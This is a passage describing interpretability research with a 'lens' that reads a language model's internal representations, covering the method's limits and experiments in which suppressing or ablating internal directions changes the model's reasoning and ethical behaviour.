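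In models trained further after pretraining, the lens shows reactions such as empathy or safety concerns while the model is still processing the user's message. These reactions might affect the tone of the whole answer, but they are not the answer itself, and the model does not necessarily write the words the lens shows. The method is therefore not a direct test for forward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. It also misses most concepts that take more than one token to name, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

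The researchers tested whether the model uses what the lens reads. When they suppressed the J-space, a model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations even when no one interrupted it, though they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens in those situations. Removing the corresponding directions reversed most of the improvement, so representations of reflections the model never wrote down had affected what it did write.
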